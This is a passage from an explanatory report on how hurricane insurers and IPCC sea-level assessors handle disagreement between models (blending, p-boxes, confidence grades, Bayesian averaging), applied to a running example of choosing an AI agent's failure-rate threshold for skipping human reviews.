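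RMS sold the weighted average of all 13 models. It set the weights by testing how well the models predicted hurricane activity in successive five-year periods over the past 50 years, but did not publish the scoring rule. The choice of rule matters because different rules can favour different models and there is little data. The record contains about 300 hurricanes, only a third of them major, and at most 120 years of usable data on how often they strike, which is too short a period to check a one-in-200-year loss.

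An average also hides how much the models' estimates differ. On one-minute tasks, the example agent's log-logistic and Weibull failure rates average 0.98%, which happens to be the same as the ceiling model's rate. A manager who received only that figure could not tell whether both models gave that rate or one gave a rate three times the other's.

### The dispute over the medium-term rate

RMS introduced the medium-term rate after hurricanes did record damage in 2004 and 2005. For the first version, which covered 2006 to 2010, four climate experts weighted the factors that drive hurricane activity. The forecast raised the estimated risk along the Gulf and Atlantic coasts by 21% to 40%. The other two main vendors soon produced their own short-term views.

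Consumer groups objected and accused RMS of colluding with insurers. After Andrew, insurers had told them that models based on very long periods would keep prices stable, and now a five-year forecast was pushing prices up. A specialist who reviewed the model for Florida told reporters that RMS had not satisfactorily answered some questions, especially about its reliance on a small group of experts. RMS withdrew the model from Florida's review in 2007, and South Carolina later banned short-term views from the setting of home insurance rates. Reinsurers and rating agencies did not need the states' permission to use the new rate, and they adopted it. Rating agencies calculated from it that insurers in the southern Atlantic states were $82 billion short of the capacity they needed.

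No major hurricane struck the United States between 2006 and 2010, despite the forecasts, and one critic compared the forecasts' skill to that of random guessing.

Five years is a short test, though. Suppose the long-term average is 0.6 major hurricane strikes a year, which is close to the historical rate, and the medium-term view implied 30% more. If strikes are independent, the chance of none in five years is about 5% at the lower rate and 2% at the higher. The quiet years embarrassed RMS, but they were weak evidence about which model was right, favouring the long-term rate by odds of only about 2.5 to 1. Similarly, one good month from an AI agent would be weak grounds for a company to switch failure models.

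The two rates have coexisted ever since. RMS promoted the medium-term rate as its state-of-the-art view, but its certification in Florida was based on the long-term one. In 2007, AIR began selling its warm-ocean forecast as a supplement to its main view. Offering both numbers is more honest than offering one, but it lets each party choose the one it prefers. Reinsurers and rating agencies tend to choose the higher estimate, while regulators and consumer groups tend to choose the lower.

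### What Florida makes modellers disclose

Florida set up the Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology in 1995 to decide which models are accurate and reliable enough for setting home insurance rates. Other coastal states tend to follow its decisions. Its latest rules are in the *Hurricane Standards Report of Activities as of November 1, 2025* (2025). Modellers had until 1 November 2026 to apply under these rules, and the commission is due to start reviewing the applications in January 2027.

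The most useful requirement for comparing modellers is a table of losses at 11 return periods, from 5 years to 10,000. Every modeller has to complete it for the same three sets of property, so any differences between the tables must come from the models. The commission publishes the final submissions for the models it accepts, so anyone can compare them. A company could report on an agent in the same way, with a row for each task length and a column for each failure model.

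Modellers must also compare their results with real insurance claims, including those from Hurricanes Irma, Michael and Ian and, where data exist, Helene and Milton. They have to identify which inputs affect the results most and how much each adds to the uncertainty. The commission wants them to vary all the inputs at once, because changing one at a time misses how they interact. A modeller that adjusts its landfall rates for climate change has to plot them with and without the adjustment. This last requirement comes closest to reporting structural uncertainty, since readers can see how a single disputed assumption changes the result.

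Most of the other requirements concern uncertainty within one model. For instance, each modeller must simulate enough storms to bring the standard error of its average losses below 2.5% in every county. Two modellers can both meet that limit and still disagree by far more than 2.5%. The commission votes on each model separately and defines an "accurate" model as one that meets its standards, adding that accuracy need not mean exact agreement with known facts. Two models can therefore both be officially accurate while giving very different losses.

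Vendors treat much of their models' design as a trade secret, so the commission sends experts to inspect the models on site and discusses the secrets in closed meetings. This allows a more thorough review than a public hearing could, but policyholders and other outsiders cannot check it. In November 2025, five of the commission's 12 seats were vacant, including those for experts in statistics and meteorology, although the separate inspection team had specialists in both.

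Mixides (2025), in *Moody's releases Version 25 of North Atlantic Hurricane Models for insurance applications*, reported that the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology had approved the latest RMS model on 12 June 2025. The approval expires on 1 November 2027, according to a letter from the commission (Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology, 2025).

### What insurers do with the results

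Under the section of the Florida Statutes titled *Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology*, insurers setting home insurance rates must use an accepted model and may not adjust it. This prevents an insurer from changing a model to justify a higher price. The section expressly allows a straight average of several models for home flood insurance, but does not mention averaging for hurricanes. It does not appear to prevent an insurer from filing whichever accepted model gives the price it wants, and a manager could use the same loophole with the example agent.

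Insurers have more freedom when they manage their own risk, and many develop a "house view" by adjusting what the vendors supply. The best recent evidence comes from Bermuda, one of the world's largest reinsurance centres, where the regulator surveys the larger property and casualty insurers every year. The Bermuda Monetary Authority's *Catastrophe Risk Modelling 2024 Report* (2025) gives these figures:

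| Practice | 2020 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Use both AIR and RMS | 28.6% | 13.3% |
| Hold licences for both | 61.7% | 34.8% |
| Use a near-term view of hurricane frequency | 64.6% | 73.9% |
| Have a model of their own | 41.3% | 41.3% |
| Average loading added to modelled extreme losses | 6.6% | 11.9% |

Consulting both main vendors is the most direct way to discover a disagreement, but few of these insurers still do it. The share that did was still 30.3% in 2023. The 2024 percentages are consistent with about 30 respondents, so the drop may amount to only half a dozen companies. But licences for both have declined every year since 2020, which suggests a real trend. Insurers that use several models commonly blend them by averaging either the probabilities or the losses.

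Bermuda's insurers now generally use the near-term view that several states rejected for homeowners' insurance. The same hurricane can therefore be assigned a higher frequency when a Florida family's insurer buys reinsurance than when the family buys insurance.

Insurers add a percentage, called a loading, to a model's result to cover what it may have missed, such as rising repair costs. In 2024, 57.9% of the insurers estimated their loading rather than working it out analytically. The average loading, 11.9%, is small compared with the disagreement between vendors. Adding it to the lowest estimate for the one-in-250-year Florida hurricane would raise $54 billion to about $60 billion, still far below $151 billion. The comparison is rough, because the estimates are ten years older and insurers set different loadings for different regions and perils. Even so, a loading of this size is better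 suited to covering a known shortcoming in a good model than the possibility that the insurer chose the wrong model.

*Making confident decisions with model ensembles* reports that some insurers instead multiply the average probability by a number above one, and that managers far removed from the modelling usually choose this number ad hoc. With a multiplier of two, a one-in-200-year loss becomes a one-in-100-year loss. The paper proposes replacing this method with the confidence approach, in which decision-makers consider a wider range of probabilities when more is at stake.

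Doubling the log-logistic failure rate would not protect the company in the running example. On one-minute tasks, the doubled rate is just under the 1% limit, so the company would skip the reviews, and it would lose money if the Weibull model were right. To cover the Weibull estimate, it would need to triple the rate on one-minute tasks and multiply it by about eight on one-second tasks, so no single multiplier can replace reporting both models.

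### When everyone relies on the same model

If an insurer goes bankrupt because it picked the wrong model, its customers can move to a competitor, but if every insurer picked that same model, the competitors may fail too. *A simulation of the insurance industry* (Heinrich, Sabuco and Farmer, 2019) tests how much difference it makes when insurers share a model.

The researchers simulated insurers and reinsurers that collect premiums, cover catastrophes in four regions and go bankrupt if they cannot pay. Each firm used one risk model. All the models were equally accurate overall, but each underestimated the risk in a different region. The researchers ran 400 simulations of 4,000 months with all the firms sharing one model, then repeated them with the same catastrophes but with the firms divided among two, three and four models. They also repeated the simulations with a lower safety margin,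 so firms held less capital against the same risks.

| Risk models in use | Events in which over 10% of firms failed | The same, with a lower safety margin |
|---|---|---|
| One | 4,212 | 22,486 |
| Two | 3,013 | 16,137 |
| Three | 1,981 | 12,419 |
| Four | 1,561 | 10,323 |

Moving from one model to four cut mass failures by 63%. The total number of bankruptcies hardly changed, so the main effect was that fewer failures happened at the same time. With four models there were also about 30% more insurers, and fewer risks went uninsured. In Artemis' *Multi-risk model approach can build stronger catastrophe insurance industry*, the researchers call on regulators to encourage the use of a wider range of approved models.

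The simulation probably overstates the benefit of using different models. It was designed so that the models' errors fell in different regions, which meant that a disaster one model had underestimated would harm only the firms using that model. Real vendors rely on the same short record and the same scientific literature, so they may well share their worst mistakes. Heinrich and colleagues, whose work an insurer funded, describe their simulated world as entirely hypothetical. Their results also show that safety margins mattered more than model diversity. There were more than twice as many mass failures when firms had the lower margin and four models were in use as when firms had the higher margin and all used one model.

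In the Bermuda surveys, the share of insurers relying on a single vendor's model rose from 39% in 2011 to 87% in 2024. The market as a whole was still split between two models in 2024, with half of the insurers using only AIR and over a third using only RMS, so this is not quite the danger the researchers describe. But fewer firms can now see the disagreement between models for themselves.

Companies that deploy AI agents could end up in a worse position. They run agents on the same few AI models, and they could easily adopt METR's log-logistic formula as the standard for setting thresholds. If that formula underestimates failures on short tasks, they would all stop reviewing the same kinds of work.

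## How climate assessors report disagreement about extreme outcomes

Insurers have to buy several catastrophe models to find out how much they disagree, whereas the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research for governments, has to fit all the competing estimates into one report. This has been especially difficult for sea-level rise because, like the example agent's failure models, the models agree fairly well about the middle of the range but not about the top. *Communicating future sea-level rise uncertainty and ambiguity to assessment users* (Kopp, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2023) traces how successive IPCC reports handled this disagreement and how coastal planners interpreted them. These researchers have all worked for the IPCC, and many helped write its 2021 sea-level chapter, so they know the subject well but are not neutral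 about which approach was best.

### Likelihood and confidence

IPCC authors grade their findings on two scales. Likelihood is how probable an outcome is. Confidence is how far the authors trust the evidence behind a finding, including any probability in it. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, gave seven likelihood terms fixed meanings:

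| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

These words are too coarse for an autonomy threshold. An agent that fails on one task in 150 and an agent that fails on one in a million would both be "exceptionally unlikely" to fail. Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer numbers when authors have enough information to give them.

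To rate their confidence, authors first grade the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. They then combine the two grades, by judgement, into one of five levels from very low to very high. A confidence level is not a probability. Authors who have low confidence in a projection of two metres of sea-level rise do not trust the available estimates, but they do not necessarily think two metres improbable. Low confidence therefore corresponds closely to what decision theorists call ambiguity.

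Mastrandrea and colleagues also advise authors on how precise to be. Authors who know only the direction of a change should report only that. With better evidence they can give an order of magnitude, then a range, then a probability, and finally a full distribution. They should normally give a probability only if their confidence is high or very high. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that experts tend to underestimate structural uncertainty, and that groups tend to converge on a shared view and become overconfident in it. One remedy is for each author to write down an estimate before the group discussion. Analysts who have fitted several failure models to an agent's results could do the same with very little effort.

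### Leaving the ice out of the table

Most of the uncertainty about extreme sea-level rise comes from the West Antarctic Ice Sheet. It rests largely on rock below sea level, and floating ice shelves around its edge hold it back. In 1978 the glaciologist John Mercer warned that warming could destroy those shelves, and said nobody could tell whether the models were too optimistic or too pessimistic.

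The IPCC's first three reports, in 1990, 1995 and 2001, left rapid ice loss out of their sea-level tables. They treated it as improbable, though they had little basis for giving it any probability. The 1995 report, for example, acknowledged that too little was known to quantify the risk of an ice-sheet collapse, but still called its likelihood low.

According to *Evolution of 21st Century Sea-level Rise Projections* (2018), upper projections of sea-level rise this century fell and narrowed from 1.32–1.81 metres in the 1980s to 0.57–0.86 metres by the IPCC's fourth report in 2007. They have since spread out again, to 0.46–2.54 metres in studies published after the fifth report. The paper suggests that the earlier narrowing was "somewhat premature", since it came just before scientists observed unexpected changes in the ice sheets. Agreement among models is weak evidence if they all leave out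 the same process, which is a reason for caution when several AI failure models agree but all measure difficulty only by task length.

By 2007 those observations had made the old approach hard to defend. The fourth report deliberately gave no best estimate or likely range. Its table showed the 5th to 95th percentiles of the model results, under a heading explaining that these excluded future rapid changes in ice flow. The report estimated that faster ice flow could add up to 0.17 metres but did not include this in the totals. Some observers called the decision courageous, while others thought that including some ice processes and excluding others would confuse people. Kopp and colleagues suspect that some planners simply used the numbers in the table. Others were more careful, such as the British assessors who drew up a separate high-end scenario in 2009 for contingency planning.

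The IPCC's fifth report, in 2013, did give likely ranges for sea-level rise. For very high emissions, the range was 0.49 to 0.95 metres by 2100, measured from the 1995–2014 average that the IPCC (2021) later adopted. The authors had taken the range that contained 90% of the model results and downgraded it to "likely" to allow for errors the models might share. They meant that there was roughly a one-in-three chance of an outcome outside it, but they mentioned the downgrade in a footnote to the summary table and explained the one-in-three figure in a letter to the journal *Science*.

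Kopp and colleagues examined five regional assessments that used these numbers and had no IPCC author on the team. Four took the likely range to have a 90% probability. One took it to have at least 66%, the standard IPCC definition, and none read it as the authors intended. If the remaining probability divides evenly between the two ends, planners who assumed 90% would put the chance of more than 0.95 metres at 5% instead of about 17%.

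The fifth report also warned, both in the text and beside the tables, that the collapse of parts of the Antarctic ice sheet could add up to several tenths of a metre to sea level rise. Four of the five regional assessments made some allowance for extra Antarctic ice loss, but only one gave the IPCC's warning as its reason. Five assessments are a small sample, but they suggest that assessors are less likely to use a caveat in words than a number in a table.

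### Four distributions and two bands

For the sixth report, published in 2021, the sea-level authors included the disagreement in their numerical projections by using a probability box, or p-box. A cumulative distribution gives, for each amount of sea-level rise, the probability that the actual rise will be that much or less. A p-box is the shaded area between the outermost curves when several cumulative distributions are plotted on one chart. It is wider where the distributions disagree more. The authors worked in four steps.

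1. They produced four distributions for sea-level rise by 2100, which differed in how they estimated the loss of polar ice. Two came from projects that compare many ice-sheet models. The third used a single Antarctic model that includes marine ice-cliff instability, the hypothesis that tall ice cliffs will collapse one after another once the floating shelves in front of them have gone. The fourth used structured expert judgement, a formal procedure for collecting and combining specialists' estimates.
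2. They combined the first two distributions in a medium-confidence p-box. Its central range runs from the lower of the two 17th percentiles to the higher of the two 83rd percentiles.
3. They added the ice-cliff and expert distributions to make a wider, low-confidence p-box.
4. They attached the word "likely" only to the central range of the medium-confidence p-box.

The results for very high emissions, in metres above the 1995–2014 average, were:

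| Source of the estimate | Median, 2100 | 17th–83rd percentile, 2100 | 17th–83rd percentile, 2150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-confidence p-box | 0.77 | 0.63–1.01 | 0.98–1.88 |
| Ice-cliff model | 0.99 | 0.82–1.19 | 2.57–4.82 |
| Expert judgement | 1.00 | 0.70–1.60 | 1.22–2.94 |
| Low-confidence p-box | 0.88 | 0.63–1.60 | 0.98–4.82 |

"Likely" here means a probability of at least 66%. The first two distributions both have a 17th percentile of at least 0.63 metres and an 83rd percentile of at most 1.01, so each puts at least 66% of its probability between those values. By the same reasoning, all four distributions put at least 66% of their probability between 0.63 and 1.60 metres. The authors gave that wider range no likelihood because they did not trust two of the distributions enough. They had only one model of ice-cliff collapse, and nobody had examined the experts' reasoning in detail.

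The upper ends of the two ranges for 2100 differ by 59 centimetres. The chance of a rise of more than 1.01 metres is at most 17% under the first two distributions but nearly 50% under the other two, whose medians are just below 1.01 metres. A city that built its defences for 1.01 metres could face either level of risk, depending on which distribution is right.

The median of the low-confidence p-box is less informative than its ends. A p-box needs no weights, but its median of 0.88 metres equals the average of the four distributions' medians, weighted equally. That average gives half the weight to the two distributions in which the assessors had low confidence.

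Estimates of sea-level rise differ much less under low emissions. In the IPCC's low-emissions scenario, the likely range is 0.32 to 0.62 metres by 2100, while the experts' central range is 0.38 to 0.79. But the IPCC could produce low-confidence projections only for low and very high emissions, because too few studies covered the scenarios in between. Kopp and colleagues consider this a notable gap, since current policies point to emissions in the middle.

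### A storyline for the top of the range

The sixth report supplements its two percentiles with a storyline, a physically plausible account of how events might unfold, to show planners how an extreme rise could come about. In this storyline, strong warming breaks up Antarctica's floating ice shelves earlier than the models project. The Thwaites and Pine Island glaciers lose their support, and their ice cliffs may begin to collapse. Greenland also melts faster than expected, with more summers like that of 2019, when it lost a record 500 billion tonnes of ice. The same warming drives all of these processes, so they would probably happen together. An extreme rise could come from one or two of them reaching the top of their plausible range, or from several being moderately bad.

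The IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* shows this storyline as a dashed curve above the shaded likely ranges. The curve follows the 83rd percentile of the low-confidence p-box for very high emissions. According to the accompanying text, a rise approaching 2 metres by 2100 "cannot be ruled out". That is above the curve's 1.60 metres but below the p-box's 95th percentile of 2.3 metres.

The label on the curve, "low-likelihood, high-impact storyline", is misleading. The IPCC defines such outcomes as having a probability that is "low or not well known". Kopp and colleagues explain that "not well known" is the relevant part here, although they also consider emissions that high improbable. If emissions did follow that path, the chance of a rise above the dashed curve by 2100 would be 17% under the experts' distribution, which few people would guess from the words "low-likelihood".

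The assessors also estimated when the sea would pass a given level, which suits planners who build defences in stages. Under very high emissions, the medium-confidence projections put a one-metre rise between about 2100 and 2150. If the low-confidence processes are included, it could come by about 2080.

### What planners kept

Several US states had already tried other ways of showing the extremes, and the IPCC authors drew on some of them. Maryland's assessors drafted tables with both higher- and lower-confidence projections, then moved the lower-confidence ones into the text because they worried that the tables would not make the difference in confidence clear. Their concern was reasonable, but planners had tended to overlook extreme projections when the IPCC's fifth report put them in the text.

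California's assessors listed several percentiles in one table, followed by an extreme scenario with no probability attached. State officials later drew boxes around the columns and told planners which to use. Projects that needed little caution could use the 83rd percentile, while those that needed the most should use the extreme scenario. New Jersey's assessors used p-boxes without plotting them. They gave the lower end of the likely range a "greater than 83%" chance of being exceeded and the upper end a "less than 17%" chance.

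National and international bodies have treated the sixth report's wide band differently. The Hong Kong Observatory reprints the low-confidence columns, including the 4.82 metres for 2150, and notes that they are not likely ranges. The projection chart in the European Environment Agency's *Observed and projected change in global mean sea level* includes only processes in which the IPCC has at least medium confidence. The IPCC kept the dashed curve in its later synthesis report. A US federal task force used the sixth report to lower its highest scenario for 2100 from 2.5 metres to 2.0.

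Engineers who need one number have to collapse the band again. *A flood damage allowance framework for coastal protection with deep uncertainty* (2019) does this openly, with a weight β between 0 and 1:

*P* = β × *P*(high) + (1 − β) × *P*(low)

*P*(high) and *P*(low) are the distributions at the two edges of the p-box. A planner who is more worried about an Antarctic collapse chooses a larger β. The edges also depend on judgement, because the researchers kept them from crossing by cutting off the largest possible ice loss at a point they call arbitrary.

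The same formula works for the example agent's one-minute tasks, with the Weibull failure rate as the high edge and the log-logistic rate as the low one. The combined rate stays under the 1% limit as long as β is no more than about 0.51. A small shift in how far a manager leans towards the Weibull, near an even split, can therefore decide whether they keep or skip the reviews, and the formula gives no guidance on choosing β.

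### How well people understand the terms

Experiments by the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues found that members of the public read the IPCC's likelihood words as closer to even odds than the IPCC intends. Printing the numbers beside the words helped. Mastrandrea and colleagues cite evidence that people also interpret a likelihood term differently depending on how serious the consequences seem. If so, readers could take the same word to mean different probabilities for a duplicate email and a deleted database. A 10% chance of dying also sounds worse than a 90% chance of surviving, so the guidance suggests that authors consider giving both.

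These findings concern individual words, and there is much less evidence on whether people understand a likely range presented beside a low-confidence one. The abstract of an early version of Kopp and colleagues' review, *Communicating projection uncertainty and ambiguity in sea-level assessment* (2022), calls research on such methods "limited and not systematic". The published version leaves open whether the sixth report's approach works. Sea-level researchers Horton and Grandey observe that models and expert judgement complement each other but that planners find the two sets of projections very difficult to use.

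Some of the confusion comes from the IPCC, which changed the meaning of "likely range" twice in eight years. In 2013, its sea-level chapter used the term for a probability of about 66%. In 2019, a special report on the oceans and ice defined it as exactly the 17th to 83rd percentiles, and in 2021 it meant a probability of at least 66%. Author teams on the fifth assessment report also disagreed about how likelihood and confidence relate, and often didn't explain how they had combined the two.

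A more basic objection is that a low-confidence label can lead people to ignore the estimates that matter most to anyone who must avoid a disaster. To prevent this, the 2021 sea-level chapter advises planners with a low tolerance for risk to look beyond the likely range, which leaves up to about a one-in-six chance of a higher rise. It also puts the low-confidence numbers in its main tables. That seems the better solution, given what happened to the fifth report's caveat, but the evidence for it still comes mostly from a handful of cases.

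### What newer ice research does to the upper end

The ice-cliff hypothesis has become less convincing since 2021, at least for this century. In 2024, a team led by the glaciologist Mathieu Morlighem put a more physically based rule for cliff collapse into three ice-sheet models and simulated the removal of the floating ice in front of Thwaites Glacier. None produced runaway retreat there this century. This result is a good reason to doubt the earlier projections, which came from one model with a simpler rule. But the result concerns one part of Antarctica and does not rule out other causes of rapid ice loss.

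Removing the ice-cliff model from the low-confidence p-box would leave the range of sea-level rise for 2100 at 0.63 to 1.60 metres, because the experts' distribution sets the upper end. For 2150, the ice-cliff model sets the upper end, so removing it would lower that end from 4.82 to 2.94 metres.

The new evidence against ice-cliff collapse could also lower the experts' estimates, since they may have had ice cliffs in mind, but it seems unlikely on its own to bring those estimates down to the medium-confidence range. In *Ice Sheet and Climate Processes Driving the Uncertainty in Projections*, Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022) found that the dominant sources of the experts' uncertainty for this century included surface melting in Greenland and, in Antarctica, how well the floating shelves would keep holding back the ice behind them. Cliff collapse would follow the loss of those shelves,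 but losing them would speed up the ice even if no cliff collapsed.

The same is true of the example agent's models. Ruling out the ceiling model would not change the range of 99% horizons, because its estimate lies between those of the other two models. At 99.9%, its estimate is the lowest, so ruling it out would raise the lower end of the range. An analyst should therefore check which model sets each end of a range before testing any of them.

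### Reporting the example agent in this format

An evaluator could use the same format for the agent that succeeds half the time on 10-hour tasks. The ranges below cover the log-logistic, Weibull and ceiling models, and the grades are one reasonable judgement of the evidence.

| Finding | Range across the models | Evidence | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | About 10 hours | Medium | High | High |
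| 80% horizon | 91 to 113 minutes | Medium | High | Medium |
| 99% horizon | 31 seconds to 2.4 minutes | Limited | Low | Low |
| Failure rate on one-minute tasks | 0.49% to 1.48% | Limited | Low | Low |
| 99.9% horizon | None to 9 seconds | Limited | Low | Very low |

The three curves in the example meet at 10 hours by design. With real results they would differ somewhat there, though METR's comparison of curves suggests not by much. An evaluator worried that so few long tasks have measured human times could lower the first grade to medium.

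Mastrandrea and colleagues would reserve low-confidence findings for matters of major concern, and the 99% horizon qualifies because the company's 1% limit depends on it. The summary for managers could read:

> The agent succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person about 10 hours (high confidence). The longest tasks on which it succeeds 99% of the time take a skilled person between 31 seconds and 2.4 minutes (low confidence). This range covers the estimates of three models that fit the test results about equally well. The evaluators have not assigned the range a probability. On one-minute tasks, skipping a review could, on average, gain the company $2.56 or lose it $2.41.

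Both horizons belong in the same table and the same paragraph. If the evaluator puts the 99% horizon in a footnote, managers may remember only the 10-hour horizon, which would be almost no help in deciding which tasks the agent can do alone.

The evaluator can add a short storyline about how the agent's rare failures might become common. For instance, the supplier updates the agent's AI model, the new version misreads a file format that many customers use, and short tasks that used to succeed begin to fail together. No curve fitted to the old results would predict this, but the company can use the story to decide what to monitor, such as the number of format errors in the days after an update.

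Each grade also needs a written reason, so that people can see what would change it. The grade for one-minute tasks is low because the evaluator extrapolated from other tasks. A direct count of failures on about 730 such tasks could justify raising it, but would do little to justify a higher grade for the 99.9% horizon.

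## Averaging over the models

A table of rival estimates shows managers how far the failure models disagree, but the company still has to decide whether to review a one-minute task. The most common approach is to give each model a weight, take the weighted average of their failure rates, and compare it with the 1% limit. Insurers and earthquake engineers do this routinely. It works well when the test results determine the weights, but they mostly don't when failures are rare.

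### Bayesian model averaging

Bayesian model averaging treats "which model is right?" as one more uncertain fact and gives each possible answer a probability. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the models' failure rates for a task, and *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on are the models' probabilities given the test results, the averaged failure rate is:

*p̄* = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + …

Each model's weight depends on its prior probability and its marginal likelihood. The prior probability is how plausible the analyst found the model before testing. The marginal likelihood is how probable the model made the actual results, averaged over all possible values of its parameters. Bayes' rule multiplies the two and rescales the products to sum to one. Shirvaikar, Walker and Holmes (2024) explain in *A general framework for probabilistic model uncertainty* that the marginal likelihood tends to favour simple models. A flexible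 model spreads its probability over many possible results, which leaves less for the ones that occurred.

Marginal likelihoods are hard to compute, so analysts often approximate them with the Bayesian information criterion:

BIC = *d* × ln *n* − 2 × ln *L*

Here *d* is the number of adjustable parameters, *n* is the number of observations, and *L* is the probability of the results under the best-fitting parameter values. A lower BIC is better. With *π*ₖ for the prior probability of model *k*, the weights are:

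*w*ₖ = *π*ₖ × exp(−BICₖ / 2), divided by the sum of the same expression over all the models

If two models start out equally plausible, a BIC gap of 2 gives odds of 2.7 to 1 in favour of the better-scoring one, and a gap of 6 gives 20 to 1. These odds are rough. Shirvaikar and colleagues warn that the approximation's error does not vanish as the sample grows, so analysts should not treat the resulting probabilities as exact.

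Counting repeated attempts at the same task as independent results can distort the weights badly. Suppose one model has a BIC advantage of 1, which gives it odds of 1.6 to 1. If all eight attempts at each task ended the same way, an analyst who counted them as eight independent results would get an advantage of 8 and odds of 55 to 1. In practice the attempts agree often but not always, so the exaggeration would be smaller. METR avoids the problem in its fitting by using one overall success rate per task and giving less weight to tasks from large families.

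### When the prior decides

The log-logistic, Weibull and ceiling models each have two adjustable parameters, so the first term of the BIC is the same for all three. If they also fit equally well, the exponential terms cancel and *w*ₖ equals *π*ₖ, the weight the analyst started with.

That is close to what happened with METR's data, where the Weibull model fitted better for half of the AI systems and the log-logistic for the other half. It hardly matters for tasks of middling difficulty, because the models agree there and any weights give about the same average. On short tasks the weights determine the answer, as these results for the example agent show:

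| Weight on Weibull (the rest on log-logistic) | Averaged failure rate, one-minute task | Longest task at a 1% failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.59% | 2.0 minutes |
| 25% | 0.74% | 1.5 minutes |
| 50% | 0.98% | 1.0 minute |
| 75% | 1.23% | 43 seconds |
| 90% | 1.38% | 35 seconds |

Every row is consistent with the same test results.

It is hard to say which row is right. Ord and Hamilton both find the Weibull model more plausible, but Hamilton thinks researchers have weaker grounds for such beliefs about agents than in biology, and recommends staying agnostic. Even a negligible difference in fit can then change the decision. With a 60% prior on the Weibull model, the averaged failure rate on one-minute tasks is 1.08%, and the company keeps the reviews. If the log-logistic model then turns out to have a BIC advantage of 1, which few statisticians would count as evidence, the Weibull weight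 drops to 48%, the averaged rate falls to 0.96%, and the company skips the reviews.

Giving all the models equal priors is common practice, according to *Estimation, inference and model selection for jump regression models* (2026). The weight on each kind of model then depends on how many variants of it the analyst lists. With three close variants of the log-logistic model and one Weibull model, equal priors give the Weibull 25% of the weight, and the longest permitted task grows from 1 minute to about 1.5 minutes without any new data. It is safer to divide the weight first among the kinds of model and then among the variants of each kind.

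### Averaging failure rates or averaging horizons

With equal weights on the log-logistic and Weibull models, the averaged failure rate reaches 1% on tasks of just over a minute. A manager might instead average the two models' recommended limits. These are 2.4 minutes for the log-logistic model and 31 seconds for the Weibull model, so the average is about 1.45 minutes. This is over 40% longer than the limit from averaging failure rates, although the models and weights are the same.

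Only the first answer stays within the limit. On a 1.45-minute task, the log-logistic model gives a failure rate of 0.66% and the Weibull model gives 1.85%, for an average of 1.26%. The company would lose an average of $6.29 per task to save $5. Averaging the horizons goes wrong because the two curves have different slopes. Between each model's 99% horizon and 1.45 minutes, the log-logistic failure rate falls by about 0.34 percentage points, while the Weibull rate rises by about 0.85. Horizons also can't always be averaged. The ceiling model has no horizon at 99.9% reliability, but it still gives a failure rate for every task.

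Insurers have the same choice when they combine catastrophe models. *Catastrophe Model Blending* (Calder, Couper and Lo, 2013) describes both methods. Severity blending averages the losses at a given probability. If one model puts the one-in-100-year loss at 200 and another puts it at 300, the blend is 250. Frequency blending averages the probabilities of a given loss. If one model gives a loss of 200 an annual probability of 1% and the other gives it 2%, the blend is 1.5%. Frequency blending is Bayesian model averaging and corresponds to averaging the agent's failure rates, while severity blending corresponds to averaging the horizons.

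Calder and colleagues reason in favor of severity blending that if two equally good models give losses of 100 and 200, the truth probably lies between them, and 150 is unlikely to be disastrously wrong. Severity blending is also easy to do by hand. But it breaks the link between the loss curve and the simulated storms behind it, which the insurer needs to add up losses across its business or to work out what its reinsurers will pay. Calder and colleagues prefer frequency blending for those purposes. Mao (2015), in *Catastrophe Model Blending*, points out that this method takes more statistical skill and becomes difficult when the insurer wants different weights in different regions.

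The phrase "a 50-50 blend" therefore doesn't specify a single calculation. The analyst has to choose what to average and whether to use an arithmetic or a geometric mean. The geometric mean of the two horizons is 1.1 minutes, which happens to be much closer than the arithmetic mean to the answer from averaged failure rates.

Either kind of blend can be the more cautious one. The lowest and highest vendor estimates of the one-in-250-year Florida hurricane loss are $54 billion and $151 billion, which gives a severity blend of $102.5 billion. If, under both models, a loss twice as large is a quarter as likely to be exceeded, the frequency blend is higher, at about $113 billion. With curves of other shapes, the severity blend can be higher.

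### Blended premiums in Florida and Dominica

A study published by the Grantham Research Institute (2019), a climate research centre at the London School of Economics, tested how blending affects the price of hurricane insurance. The researchers assumed that an insurer charges its expected annual loss plus the cost of holding enough capital to survive a one-in-200-year loss, and that this capital costs 10% a year. They compared blending with the alpha-maxmin rule, which sets the capital by a weighted average of the highest and lowest loss estimates. Alpha, the weight on the highest estimate, represents how much the insurer dislikes ambiguity.

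The Florida case covers about 5 million homes. The researchers took 15 models of hurricane activity, most of them based on global climate models, and ran each through the same simplified loss model. They gave the 15 equal weight because nobody had a straightforward way to rank them.

| Method | Florida premium |
|---|---|
| Lowest single model | $8.8 billion |
| Frequency blend | About $9.8 billion |
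| Severity blend | About $10.5 billion |
| Equal weight on highest and lowest capital estimates | $11.3 billion |
| All weight on highest capital estimate | $13.6 billion |
| Highest single model | $16.3 billion |

The two blended figures are derived from the researchers' statement that an insurer would have to multiply them by about 1.15 and 1.08 to reach $11.3 billion. The frequency-blended premium was lower than the premiums under 12 of the 15 individual models. The premium in the fifth row is lower than the highest single-model premium because the rule uses a pessimistic figure only for capital and still averages the expected annual loss over all 15 models.

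The highest model was an outlier, a statistical model driven by sea temperatures in the part of the Atlantic where many hurricanes form. When the researchers removed it, the equal-weight premium fell to $10.07 billion, just below the severity blend ($10.11 billion) but still above the frequency blend ($9.3 billion). They also tried a stricter capital rule based on a one-in-500-year loss. All the premiums rose, but both blends remained below the equal-weight figure.

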